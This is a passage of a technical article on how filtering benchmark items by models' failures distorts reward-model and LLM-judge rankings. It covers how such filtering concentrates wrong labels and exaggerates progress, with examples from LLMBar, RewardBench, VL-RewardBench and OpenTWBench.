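Luck should move some models up and others down, but no model rose in the ranking when the filter shared its base. The weakest models also scored slightly higher on MNLI, SNLI and SocialIQA as the filters got stronger, while the other models' scores fell. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak filter would then keep the examples that break those rules, and a strong filter would remove them. If so, the strength of the filter determines which models it hurts, and more test examples wouldn't correct that.

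Li tested the two readings more directly, using the MMLU questions that were kept in MMLU-Pro. The test covered five of the filter models and 70 other systems. Of the 2,775 pairs of systems, 261 ranked in a different order on the kept questions than on all questions. Random sets with the same number of questions per subject changed the order of only 16 to 39 pairs.

Most of these changes were among systems that were close to guessing. The 31 outside systems that scored below 40% on the full question set scored between 24.2% and 27.3% on the surviving questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, within the range of 1 to 8 for random sets. Li chose the 30% cutoff after running the analysis, so it describes the pattern and is not a tested threshold.

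Harder questions explain some of the ranking changes among systems that score near chance, but perhaps not all. The questions that survived filtering changed the order in 113 of 1,191 comparisons between outside systems, while random sets matched on subject, difficulty and answer letters changed it in 46 to 63. The matched sets were slightly easier, which may explain some of the remaining difference, as may the builders' later review. Among systems scoring above 30%, the order changed in 3 of 241 comparisons, no more than with the matched sets.

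Among models outside the filter that score clearly above chance, the MMLU-Pro results show little sign that filtering distorted the ranking. The exception is the Llama-2 descendants, because the Llama-2 family accounted for half of the filter's votes.

### How a random judge can outrank a better one

A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that both fail it have picked the same answer. A judge with the same bias as the filter model will repeatedly pick the wrong answer, and its score can drop far below 50%. A judge that picks at random will score about 50% on any kept set, because its mistakes are unrelated to the filter model's. It will therefore outrank every judge whose bias brings its score well below 50%.

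Scores can also fall below chance on questions with more than two options. Phang and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the rounds of *Adversarial NLI* that annotators had written to fool it. But with three options, a score can fall at most 33 points below chance, compared with 50 points on a pair.

Falcon-180B, an open chat model from 2023, is a clear example from LLMBar. The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for six judges, using a prompt that lists general rules and asks the judge to reason before choosing. The last column is calculated from each judge's accuracy and how often its verdict stayed the same when the two responses were swapped.

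| Judge | Natural | Adversarial | Right in both orders on Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.5% | 76.6% | 70% |
| PaLM2 | 73.0% | 55.1% | 25% |
| Falcon-180B | 57.0% | 50.4% | 6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 75.5% | 39.0% | 14% |
| ChatGPT-0301 | 82.0% | 36.3% | 9% |
| ChatGPT-0613 | 74.0% | 33.2% | 10% |

Falcon ranks last on Natural but third on Adversarial. Its third place reflects little skill, because its verdict changed on about 88% of the Adversarial pairs when the answers swapped places, and each of those pairs counts as half right. Zeng and colleagues left Falcon out of their main results because of this position bias.

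ChatGPT-0613 scored 17 points lower than Falcon on the Adversarial pairs, even though it was right in both orders on more of them. It scored lower because it was wrong in both orders on 43% of the pairs, compared with only 5% for Falcon. The filter is probably not the only cause, since LLaMA-2 also scored below Falcon, and its judgments weren't used in the filter.

Whether ChatGPT-0613 or Falcon is the better judge depends on the kind of pairs it is given. ChatGPT-0613 leads by 17 points on Natural and trails by 17 on Adversarial, so giving the two parts equal weight would leave them almost tied, at 53.6% and 53.7%. If ordinary pairs outnumber trick pairs, as they probably do in most uses, ChatGPT-0613 is the better choice. If the verdicts are used to train another model and trick pairs are common, Falcon might do less damage, because its errors would mostly add noise, while ChatGPT-0613's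 would consistently reward polished answers that ignore the instruction.

### How large a gap has to be

Subsets of filtered benchmarks are often so small that chance can reorder the models. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7.3 points on the 47 pairs of LLMBar's GPTOut subset and 4.3 points on the 134 pairs of Neighbor. A 95% interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so a score of 50% on GPTOut is compatible with a true accuracy from about 36% to 64%.

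The error in the gap between two models' scores depends on how many pairs only one of them gets right. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, it is about 1.4 times the error of a single score, or roughly 10 points on GPTOut and 6 on Neighbor. It is smaller if the models tend to fail the same pairs, and also for judges such as Falcon, because a pair that counts as half right adds little variation.

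For example, the two AlpacaFarm reward models swap places between these subsets. Their gap on GPTOut is only four pairs, which could easily be luck, but their gap on Neighbor is 27 pairs, more than three times its sampling error.

The best prompts for GPT-4 are also too close to rank. Zeng and colleagues' top prompt averaged 82.8% on Adversarial, and the next best averaged 82.6%. On GPTOut, the top prompt scored lower than the plain one (72.3% vs. 76.6%), a difference of only two pairs.

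RewardBench has the same problem. The sampling error on its 319 adversarial pairs from LLMBar is about nine pairs for a model with 50% accuracy and seven for a model with 80%, or 0.3 to 0.4 points of the overall score. Many gaps between models in the original RewardBench table were hardly larger than that, so another sample of the same kind of adversarial pairs could have swapped the ranks of some neighbouring models.

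A larger kept set would reduce this error, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the filter model. In the example with models A and B, B would still lead by 60% to 50% on F's kept set even if the pool had a million pairs.

### Evidence that harder tests can rank models well

Xu, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) found in *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* that difficult items rank models better than random ones. They searched about 3,000 topics for texts that are hard to translate. Their program sampled a few texts from a topic, had several systems translate them, and sampled more heavily from the topics with the worst translations. The difficult texts separated closely ranked models more clearly than random texts did, and gave a ranking closer to the one from the whole collection.

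This method avoids some of the problems of filtering by one model's failures, because the program averaged difficulty over several systems and four languages and selected whole topics instead of individual texts. Topics that were hard for one system also tended to be hard for others. The ten hardest topics for any one of three translation systems ranked, on average, between 10th and 48th hardest for each of the others. Choosing a different system in that setting would therefore have led to many of the same topics.

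But Xu and colleagues also found that a search could exploit the quirks of a single scoring program. When they guided the search with MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, the selected topics looked harder and harder by that measure but became slightly easier by a second one over most of the search. Filtering with one reward model carries a similar risk, because the pairs it fails may be hard only for models like it.

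BigCodeBench-Hard, which uses a panel vote, is closer to the filtered reward model benchmarks. Li compared how systems rank on its 148 tasks with how they rank on all of BigCodeBench. The order changed for 935 of 11,628 pairs of systems, or about 8%. With random sets of 148 tasks, it changed for between 615 and 975 pairs. After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Li could not establish any individual reversal.

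This is fairly weak evidence that the filter did no harm. With 148 tasks, the sampling error of a score near 50% is about 4 points, and with thousands of comparisons only a very large reversal would pass the test. The 935 changes are also near the top of the random range. Still, the filter did not clearly reorder the systems more than having fewer tasks would.

Huang and colleagues also report stable rankings in OpenTWBench, with models in the same order in the leave-one-out test as on the full set of questions. In their table, however, Nemotron-Super-120B led Gemma-3-27B by 0.8 points on the full set and trailed it by 0.2 when each was held out. Both gaps are smaller than the sampling error, so this reversal means little. The comparison is also slightly imperfect because each model's held-out score comes from a slightly different selection of questions.

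The final questions also rank models much as an unfiltered test does. Across 107 models, the rank correlation with the same group's large set of Taiwanese examination questions was 0.97, where 1 means an identical order. The correlation is high partly because the models range from very weak to very strong, and partly because some lose marks on both tests for not using the required answer format. Among the top twenty models on the examination questions, it was still 0.89.

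OpenTWBench's filter was much milder than the ones that reordered the MNLI ranking. It kept 64% of the questions, and the listed filter models still scored well above chance. Its stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that a strict filter, such as VL-RewardBench's unanimous rule, would also preserve the ranking.

A high rank correlation can also hide changes in order among models with similar scores. Li cites an experiment by Qiaoyuan Zheng and Yiqu Yang, who rebuilt benchmarks from the questions that least favoured particular model families. The overall rankings stayed similar, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than they did on comparable random selections of questions. In another study Li cites, Llama and Qwen models were nearly tied, but selecting questions by features that favoured one family gave that family a lead of 6 to 11 points.

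### When to trust a filtered ranking

A ranking of two models on filtered pairs is most trustworthy when neither model nor any close relative voted in the filtering, both models score clearly above chance, and the gap between their scores is well beyond the sampling error. It also helps if the order holds on unfiltered pairs or on pairs filtered with a different model. The LLMBar comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees.

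GPT-4's lead over PaLM2 does not appear to depend on the choice of filter model. Neither model voted in the filtering. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 leads by 12 points on Adversarial, where it is ahead in all four subsets, and by 11.5 points on Natural. GPT-4 helped write the GPTInst and GPTOut pairs, but it also leads by about 13 points on Neighbor and Manual, which it did not help write.

PaLM2's lead over LLaMA-2 is probably real, but its size is uncertain. PaLM2 is 28 points ahead on Adversarial but only 5 ahead on Natural. Much of the Adversarial gap may come from LLaMA-2 making the same mistakes as the ChatGPT judges used for filtering. If the filter had used PaLM2 instead, the gap could have been much smaller, or even reversed.

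Falcon's lead over ChatGPT-0613 is not reliable evidence that Falcon is the better judge. ChatGPT, though perhaps a different version, voted in the filtering. Falcon also scores only at chance, and ChatGPT-0613 outscores it on the Natural set.

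## How filtering collects wrong and disputed labels

A filter keeps a pair when the filter model disagrees with the pair's label. Usually the model is wrong, but sometimes the label is, and the filter can't distinguish the two cases. A good filter model agrees with most correct labels and disagrees with most wrong ones, so wrong labels make up a larger share of the pairs that remain after filtering.

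Researchers who look for label errors use the same signal. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used model predictions to flag suspicious labels in test sets. They showed each flagged item they checked to five workers and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three supported it. In *RankJudge*, a benchmark generator for judges, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an average error rate of about 3% from that audit.

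Suppose a pool of 1,000 pairs has the same rate, so 970 labels are right and 30 are wrong. A filter model that judges 80% of pairs correctly will misjudge 194 of the 970, and these stay. It will also judge 24 of the 30 correctly, and these stay too, because the correct verdict contradicts the label. The kept set then has 218 pairs, and 24 of them, or 11%, have wrong labels. A better filter model makes fewer mistakes of its own but catches more of the wrong labels, so the share rises:

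| Filter model's accuracy | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong | Score of a perfect judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 194 | 24 | 11% | 89% |
| 90% | 97 | 27 | 22% | 78% |
| 95% | 48.5 | 28.5 | 37% | 63% |
| 97% | 29.1 | 29.1 | 50% | 50% |

If $w$ is the share of wrong labels in the pool and $q$ is the filter model's accuracy, the share of wrong labels in the kept set is

$$\frac{wq}{wq + (1-w)(1-q)}.$$

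This reaches one half when the filter model is right as often as the labels are ($q = 1-w$). Strong judges are close to that point. The three best judges in Hossain and colleagues' test agreed with 91 to 93% of RewardBench 2 labels.

The calculation assumes that the filter model is as accurate on wrongly labelled pairs as on the rest. It could be less accurate on them, since people probably mislabel close pairs more often than obvious ones. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) gives a rough idea of this accuracy from an audit of the test split of HH-RLHF, a collection of human preferences. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 label errors among 450 flagged pairs, and three other models disagreed with the human label on 73 to 83% of those errors. On the 38 errors that Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 also confirmed, the three models disagreed with the label 87 to 95% of the time. These rates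 may be somewhat high because AI models decided what counted as an error, and other AI models are likely to share their views.

Keeping only the pairs that every model on a panel fails can make the problem worse. If four models with 80% accuracy made independent mistakes, all four would fail fewer than 2 of the 970 correctly labelled pairs but would contradict the label on about 12 of the 30 wrongly labelled ones. Real models share many mistakes, so more correctly labelled pairs survive the filter. Even so, reviewers for VL-RewardBench kept only about a quarter of the pairs that its whole panel had failed, though they may have dropped some for reasons other than a wrong label.

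### What strong models fail

In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. To test ways of finding wrong labels, they had GPT-5.4 rule on each label after reading other models' arguments for and against it. When they ranked items by how many of the 114 models disagreed with the label, GPT-5.4 judged 73.5% of the top 200 labels wrong, excluding items with no clear best answer. When they counted only the ten strongest models, the figure was 91.5%. As in the calculation, disagreement from a stronger model is better evidence against the label.

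All 108 generative models in the study disagreed with the label on 27 items, the ones a unanimous filter with a very large panel would have kept. Land and Bikel inspected them and judged 22 labels to be wrong and the other 5 to be matters of taste, so none was a correctly labelled item that was simply hard. Several are variants of the same prompt, and most come from RM-Bench, which in its hardest setting pairs a very short chosen answer with a detailed rejected one. For a prompt requesting an escargot recipe, the chosen answer summarises the recipe in a sentence, while the rejected one gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature.

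Image benchmarks show the same effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that models tend to misclassify. Part of this estimate depends on a single annotator, who accepted 29% of the wrong labels in a control test but rejected none of the right ones. Correcting for these missed errors raises the estimate to 44%.

*RankJudge* shows a similar pattern, although Tang and colleagues didn't filter by failure. They generated pairs of conversations with a single flaw planted in one conversation, and judges had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. Tang and colleagues checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 that were ambiguous or didn't match their labels, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. They therefore dropped the hardest 5% from the published set.

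### Labels that people dispute

Some labels are neither right nor wrong, because people disagree about the answer. Phang and colleagues could measure this disagreement in their filtering experiments on MNLI and SNLI because five workers had labelled every test example. Both datasets use the majority label and exclude examples on which fewer than three workers agreed.

The stronger the filter model, the less the workers agreed on the examples that survived. The number of surviving examples didn't fall steadily with filter strength, so stronger models keeping fewer examples can't alone explain the pattern. Workers' agreement was high on the examples removed in the first round, whichever model did the filtering. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the surviving examples were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They add that a varied panel of filter models would not solve the problem,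 because every model they tried tended to keep low-agreement examples.

They also argue that such examples can be useful. Earlier studies had found that people genuinely disagree about many of them, so test designers could collect more opinions on each and have models predict the split. Plain accuracy is a poor measure for these examples because which answer wins the majority depends partly on chance. If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, most of a new group of five would favour B about 32% of the time.

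Reward models would suit this kind of test, because the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a predicted share of people. If $s$ is the share who prefer an answer and $p$ is the model's prediction, a standard penalty is

$$-\left[s \log p + (1-s)\log(1-p)\right],$$

which is smallest when $p = s$. On the 60–40 pair, a model would do best by scoring A about 0.4 points above B. A model that scored A far higher would win the pair under plain accuracy but receive a large penalty here. The method needs many opinions per pair, however, and LLMBar and RewardBench publish only one label. It also doesn't help when the label is simply a mistake.

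### Manual review in LLMBar

After the vote, Zeng and colleagues checked the pairs manually, which dealt with both disputed and wrong labels. Two experts, both co-authors who hadn't curated the set, agreed on 57 of 60 sampled adversarial pairs (95%) and 18 of 20 natural pairs (90%). Agreement on two older collections, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, was 63% and 66%. The filtered pairs therefore don't seem more disputed than the unfiltered ones, unlike the examples that survived filtering on MNLI and SNLI.

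This is good evidence that the review removed most disputed pairs, but it doesn't directly measure label errors. The experts agreed with each other on 57 pairs, but they could both have disagreed with the label on some of those. If each expert matched the label on 97.4% of pairs and their disagreements with it were independent, they would agree with each other about 95% of the time, as they did. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86% to 98%.

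Correcting an answer fixes a pair's label but doesn't show that the new pair is hard, so a pair can stay in the set after the reason for keeping it has gone. In the cube example, the ChatGPT judges voted while the chosen answer was still 144, which is wrong, and a judge could sensibly prefer the general formula in the rejected answer. Zeng and colleagues then changed 144 to 96, which made the label right, but the judges never voted on the published pair and might well have preferred 96.

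Some pairs that passed the review are still debatable. One instruction in GPTOut is "Make up a nickname for me." The chosen answer asks for an interesting fact about the user, and the rejected answer offers the nickname "Nickname". Zeng and colleagues prefer the question because nobody would accept "Nickname" as a real nickname. But the question doesn't give the user a nickname either, and some users would probably prefer a bad joke to a question.

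### Error rates in Chat Hard and other sets

Land and Bikel audited RewardBench's Chat Hard section, which includes the LLMBar pairs, with a method that uses the ability of each model. They modelled the chance that a model with ability $\theta$ agrees with an item's label as

$$c + (d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $b$ is the item's difficulty and $a$ is the steepness of the curve. The parameters $c$ and $d$ are the chances of agreement for extremely weak and extremely strong models. For each item, they fitted the curve once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$. If $d=0$ fits better, stronger models tend to move away from the label, and the method flags the item.

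It flagged 41 (10%) of the 412 Chat Hard pairs it could fit. Across all the benchmarks, 81% of flagged items had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. If those rates held in Chat Hard, about 11% of its labels would be wrong or disputed.

Land and Bikel manually reviewed the 29 Chat Hard pairs with the strongest signals. Eight came from the 45 MT-Bench pairs, a rate of 17.8%, compared with 4.0% to 6.7% for the LLMBar subsets. No filter selected the MT-Bench pairs. Their labels come from GPT-4's ratings, and in one pair the chosen answer wrongly claims that women are expected to lead business meetings in Japan. The source of the labels and the quality of the review can therefore matter more than whether a model filtered the pairs.

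One mislabeled LLMBar pair comes from the Neighbor subset, where the rejected answer was written for a similar instruction. The user asks why 3D prints come loose from the printing surface and how to prevent it. The chosen answer gives vague advice, such as using a smooth surface. The rejected answer, probably written for a question about warping, solves the user's problem better by recommending glue, a warmer bed and slower printing. The ChatGPT judges may have been right when they voted against this label.

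Several unfiltered sets have higher flag rates than LLMBar. The method flagged 32% of RM-Bench's hardest chat pairs and 21% of the RewardBench 2 items on precise instructions. It also flagged 14% of the knowledge pairs in JudgeBench, another benchmark for judges. The six flagged JudgeBench pairs with the strongest signals all came from MMLU-Pro, where the errors typically date from the expansion to ten options, after the filter had run. One is about how far a hawk's dropped prey travels. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the answer key has 198.7, so JudgeBench gives judges credit for preferring one wrong answer to another.

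A flag doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Land and Bikel's method also flagged 6 of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, an expert-written science test whose labels they treated as correct. On those six, weak models guessed and strong models converged on a plausible wrong answer. Adversarial filtering is meant to find such items, so some flagged LLMBar pairs may be correctly labeled trick questions.

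### How much room is left for improvement

Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench on the assumption that a good reward model would choose the verified answer 100% of the time. If some labels are wrong, a perfect judge scores less than that, and better judgment can't close all of the gap between the best score and 100%.

The best Chat Hard score in the earlier table of eleven models was 89.7%, which is 10.3 points below 100%. The 29 pairs that Land and Bikel reviewed make up 6.5% of Chat Hard. If a perfect judge disagreed with all 29 labels, it would score 93.5%, only 3.8 points above the best model. If it disagreed with half of them, it would score about 7 points above the best model.

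Wrong labels also shrink the differences between judges. If a share $v$ of the kept labels is wrong and a judge has the same accuracy $a$ on every kind of pair, its expected score is

$$v + (1-2v)\,a.$$

When 37% of the labels are wrong, a judge with 80% accuracy scores 58% and a perfect judge scores 63%. A 20-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only 5 points. If more than half the labels were wrong, more accurate judges would score lower.

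A model can beat the perfect judge's score only by agreeing with wrong labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) warns that because GPT-4 helped label Chat Hard, the test favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels their method flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. Some of its points therefore come from choosing the worse answer. It may have seen the test pairs in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

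## How filtering makes later models look more improved than they are

Suppose a developer releases a new reward model, M, a year after F filtered the 1,000 pairs in the earlier example. M makes 100 errors on those pairs, half as many as F or N, and 60 of those errors are on the 200 pairs that F got wrong.

| | Errors on the pool | Score on the pool | Errors on the kept set | Score on the kept set |
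|---|---|---|---|---|
| F (filter model) | 200 | 80% | 200 | 0% |
| N (outside model) | 200 | 80% | 120 | 40% |
| M (later outside model) | 100 | 90% | 60 | 70% |

M leads F by 70 points on the kept set, but its real lead is 10 points. Any outside model that, like N, is exactly as good as F and shares 60% of F's errors would get 40 of those 70 points.

The other 30 points are M's real lead over N, enlarged by the filter. M makes 100 fewer errors than N on the pool, which is a lead of 10 points. Sixty of those 100 errors are on the 200 kept pairs, which makes the lead there 30 points.

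The share of errors that a new model removes is a steadier measure of improvement than the gain in points. M makes half as many errors as N on both the pool and the kept set. Filtering doesn't change this comparison because F shares 60% of each model's errors. Compared with F itself, however, M makes 50% fewer errors on the pool and 70% fewer on the kept set.

Newer models may share a smaller part of their errors with an old filter model. Suppose another later model makes 200 errors, like N, but only 80 of them fall on F's pairs. It scores 60% on the kept set, 20 points above N, though it is no more accurate overall. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest this can happen, since the errors of strong recent judges had almost no correlation with those of small open ones. Comparing outside models from different years can therefore still overstate progress.

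### Chat Hard scores since 2023

Most Chat Hard pairs come from LLMBar, so Zeng and colleagues' 2023 results give a rough starting point. Weighting their plain-prompt scores by the number of Adversarial and Natural pairs gives about 78% for GPT-4, 66% for PaLM2 and 43% for the June version of ChatGPT.

In *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 80.1% on Chat Hard as a prompted judge. That is a gain of 37 points in three years over ChatGPT, the filter model, but a gain of 14 points over PaLM2 and only 2 over GPT-4, which were both outside the filter.

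These gains are approximate because the prompts differ and the two sets of pairs are not quite the same. DeepSeek-V4-Flash isn't one of the strongest models of 2026, so 80% may not be the current limit. But the choice of starting model clearly matters more here than any change between 2023 and 2026.

Later scores don't rise steadily either. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on a small, carefully chosen set of preference pairs. The table combines their results with later ones from Yue and colleagues. The Chat section contains ordinary chat pairs.

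| Model | Tested | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 2024 | 96.1% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 700,000 general pairs | 2024 | 98.0% | 67.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 95.8% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 2024 | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 2026 | 94.4% | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 2026 | 95.0% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with written guidance | 2026 | 95.9% | 87.6% |

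The highest Chat Hard score in the table is from 2024. The two Llama-3.1-8B reward models differ by 20 points on Chat Hard, though the same team trained both. Chat scores barely change, partly because they are already near the maximum. But the Skywork version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 61% fewer errors than the other version on Chat Hard and about twice as many on Chat, so a general improvement in judging can't fully explain its higher Chat Hard score.

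### VL-RewardBench and a base model that voted

At the end of 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2% on VL-RewardBench and GPT-4o scored 65.8%. R1-Reward, a judge trained to reason before it chooses, reached 71.9% in 2025. Later that year, *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported 82.2% for a reward model of the same name and 84.4% for a combination of two versions.

BaseReward leads Gemini 1.5 Pro by 15 points on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro had already scored above 95% on the unfiltered random samples, so later models could improve on it by less than 5 points there. The comparison is inexact because a quarter of VL-RewardBench consists of reasoning pairs from elsewhere. Even so, most people reading about a 15-point gain would probably expect a gain of more than 5 points on ordinary pairs.

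One version of BaseReward gives a more direct measure of the effect, because its base model, Qwen2-VL-7B, was one of the models used to filter the pairs. This version scored 78.5%, or about 982 of the 1,250 pairs. Only 318 of the pairs are reasoning pairs, so it must have got at least 664 of the 932 filtered pairs right, or 71%. Qwen2-VL-7B, prompted as a judge, had got about 22% of them right.

Training therefore appears to have added at least 49 points on the filtered pairs. But Qwen2-VL-7B had already scored 67 to 69% on the random samples, so a perfect judge would have scored at most 34 points higher there. Selection must account for at least 15 points of the apparent improvement.

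The outside model, InternVL2-8B, gained less from training than Qwen2-VL-7B did, although the two had matched on the random samples. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from several base models. The InternVL2-8B version scored 69.8% on VL-RewardBench, about 25 points more than the same model had scored as a prompted judge. The Qwen2-VL-7B version scored 78.0%, up from roughly 30%, assuming the prompted model was close to guessing on the reasoning pairs.

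Part of this difference may be real, since the Qwen2-VL-7B version also scored 9 points higher on another image benchmark, MM-RLHF-Reward Bench. But Qwen2-VL-7B had many more points to recover, because the test pairs were selected partly using its own failures.

Results on Multimodal RewardBench, a test of 5,000 items that also covers coding and safety, give a different picture of progress:

| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
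|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.2% | 71.9% |
| R1-Reward | 71.9% | 82.2% |
| BaseReward | 82.2% | 72.8% |

BaseReward leads GPT-4o by 16 points on one test and 2 on the other, and its ranking relative to R1-Reward reverses between the two. Zhang and colleagues blame a lack of coding preferences in BaseReward's training data, and the model scored only 50.3% on the coding items. The two benchmarks cover different tasks, so the reversal doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, but it does show how much a claim of progress can depend on the choice of test.

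### Better judging or better preparation

Part of the Skywork gain probably comes from training on pairs that resemble the test. Of the roughly 82,000 training pairs, 8,504 come from OffsetBias, a collection whose rejected answers look well made but contain specific errors. LLMBar's trick pairs work in much the same way. But Liu and colleagues (2024) changed the whole training mixture, so their comparison doesn't show how many points OffsetBias contributed.

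Training on trick pairs is legitimate, and it could teach a model to resist polished but wrong answers in general. RM-Bench's hardest setting tests this, because the rejected answer there has the more attractive style. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Gemma-based Skywork model from 2024 scored 42.1% in that setting and the Llama-based one 49.3%. Both scores are below chance, yet the same versions scored 89.9% and 88.4% on Chat Hard. Some of RM-Bench's labels are wrong, but the models seem to have learned much more about the tricks in Chat Hard than about misleading style in general.

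Zhang and colleagues found a similarly narrow effect with images. A reward model trained only on RLAIF-V, a set of 83,000 preference pairs, scored 92.4% on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs and 55.4% on its reasoning pairs. Their default training data also included pairs from VLFeedback, one of VL-RewardBench's sources. A model can learn a dataset's patterns without training on any of the test pairs.

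A judge can also improve on the test without any training. Yue and colleagues had a language model study 100 labelled cases from each section of RewardBench and write guidance for the judge. On the remaining cases, the guidance raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score by 7.5 points on Chat Hard and 0.9 points on Chat. It raised Qwen3-8B's score by 8 points on Chat Hard and lowered it slightly on Chat. The guidance may only explain what the labels reward, such as following the instruction exactly. It would help a user with the same priorities, but it does not improve the underlying model.

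Reasoning before the verdict explains less of the gain on VL-RewardBench than one might expect, because BaseReward's record doesn't depend on it. When Zhang and colleagues trained different kinds of reward model on the same data, one that directly outputs a score reached 75.6%, while R1-Reward's method, which writes out its reasoning first, reached 71.4%.

Reasoning helps more on other tests. On JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions in knowledge, mathematics and coding, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 74.8% at low reasoning effort to 86.2% at high effort. Such gains are real improvements in judging, but they require more computation per verdict, and a fair comparison would give an older judge the same chance to reason.

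Leaked test data is another possible explanation. The RewardBench team warned Liu and colleagues that about 5,000 of Skywork's training prompts might overlap with the benchmark. A check found matching phrases for 673 RewardBench prompts. Some of the overlap was hard to avoid, because LLMBar took instructions from Alpaca, which many developers use for training.

After Liu and colleagues removed most of the matches and retrained, the Llama-based model rose by 1.1 points on Chat Hard and the Gemma-based one fell by 1.5. Removing every matched prompt gave nearly the same results. The overlapping prompts therefore can't explain a 20-point gain, although this test doesn't rule out reworded copies of test pairs. Liu and colleagues held back two later models that scored 96.8% and 95.5% on RewardBench, partly because they couldn't tell whether such high scores came from overfitting or a better reward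 signal.

### The dispute over public test pairs

The dispute over leaked test data became public with the second generation of Skywork models. The best of these, trained from Llama-3.1-8B on up to 40 million preference pairs, set records on seven benchmarks, including 97.8% on RewardBench. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang (2025) found such large and widespread gains hard to believe, especially because the team had not released the training data. The prompts and answers for almost all the benchmarks were public by October 2024.

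Wang tested this indirectly. The knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an unusual request to write the answer letter five times in a row. Wang removed this request and the repeated letters, which should not change which answer is correct, and rescored five Skywork models of about the same size. Four lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points. The fifth, the record-setting model, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%, below the 70.1% scored by another Skywork model trained on less data.

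This suggests that the best model had adapted unusually closely to the test's format. The evidence is limited, since there are only 154 questions and the extra loss is about 14 questions. Wang says it is possible but not certain that the developers used test data. A model could also learn the format from legitimate training material with the same unusual instruction.

To guard against contamination, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed training examples that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched again for runs as short as five words, this time including the answers. A language model reviewed the new matches and found no real contamination. The review covered only passages with matching words, so it could have missed paraphrases, which are one of Wang's main worries.

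They also tested whether their reward models are useful outside the benchmarks. A Llama-3.1-8B chat model trained with the new Skywork reward model averaged 40.9 on four chat tests, compared with 34.4 when trained with the 2024 Gemma-based one. The new reward model also agreed with human choices on 81.2% of a private set of pairs, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. This is good evidence of real progress, but both results come from a different version, trained on 26 million pairs, so they don't show whether the model that lost 13.6 points in Wang's test really improved.

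Both sides agree that a high RewardBench score proves little by itself. Liu and colleagues found that as RewardBench scores rise from about 80% to over 90%, results on newer benchmarks may rise, fall or stay the same. In their table, QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats an older model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, by 94.4% to 84.7% on RewardBench. On the six other benchmarks, the older model has the higher average, 64.6% to 60.1%.

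Small changes in wording can also change which model ranks first. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 transformations to RewardBench that should not affect which answer is better. They paraphrased the text, added typos or quotation marks, and in some cases inserted distracting instructions. Accuracy fell for top models of all kinds, sometimes below chance. Of seven reward models, the one with the best original score lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. When they swapped the formats of right and wrong answers to math problems, one model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%.

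Such drops don't prove that a model has seen the test. Wu and colleagues trained their own reward model on a separate set of human ratings, and its score on Chat Hard fell from 70.6% to 54.1%. Its Chat score fell almost as much, from 93.6% to 78.3%, so the weakness isn't confined to filtered pairs. With paraphrasing alone, it lost 6.6 points on Chat Hard and 5.0 on Chat. A lead of a few points on Chat Hard could therefore depend on the exact wording of the pairs.

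### How long OpenTWBench's difficulty lasted

OpenTWBench shows how fast a stated difficulty can go out of date. Huang and colleagues froze their panel of seven filter models on 24 August 2026. On the final questions, those models scored between 46.9% and 74.6%. By 14 October, 51 days later, 29 of the 108 models on the public leaderboard had scored within that range and 22 had scored above it. Eight were above 85%, and the best scored 91.6%.

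Some of the 22 models may already have been good enough to beat the range on the day Huang and colleagues set it, so beating it isn't evidence of seven weeks of progress. All seven filter models had open weights, while Google's proprietary Gemini models hold the top three places.

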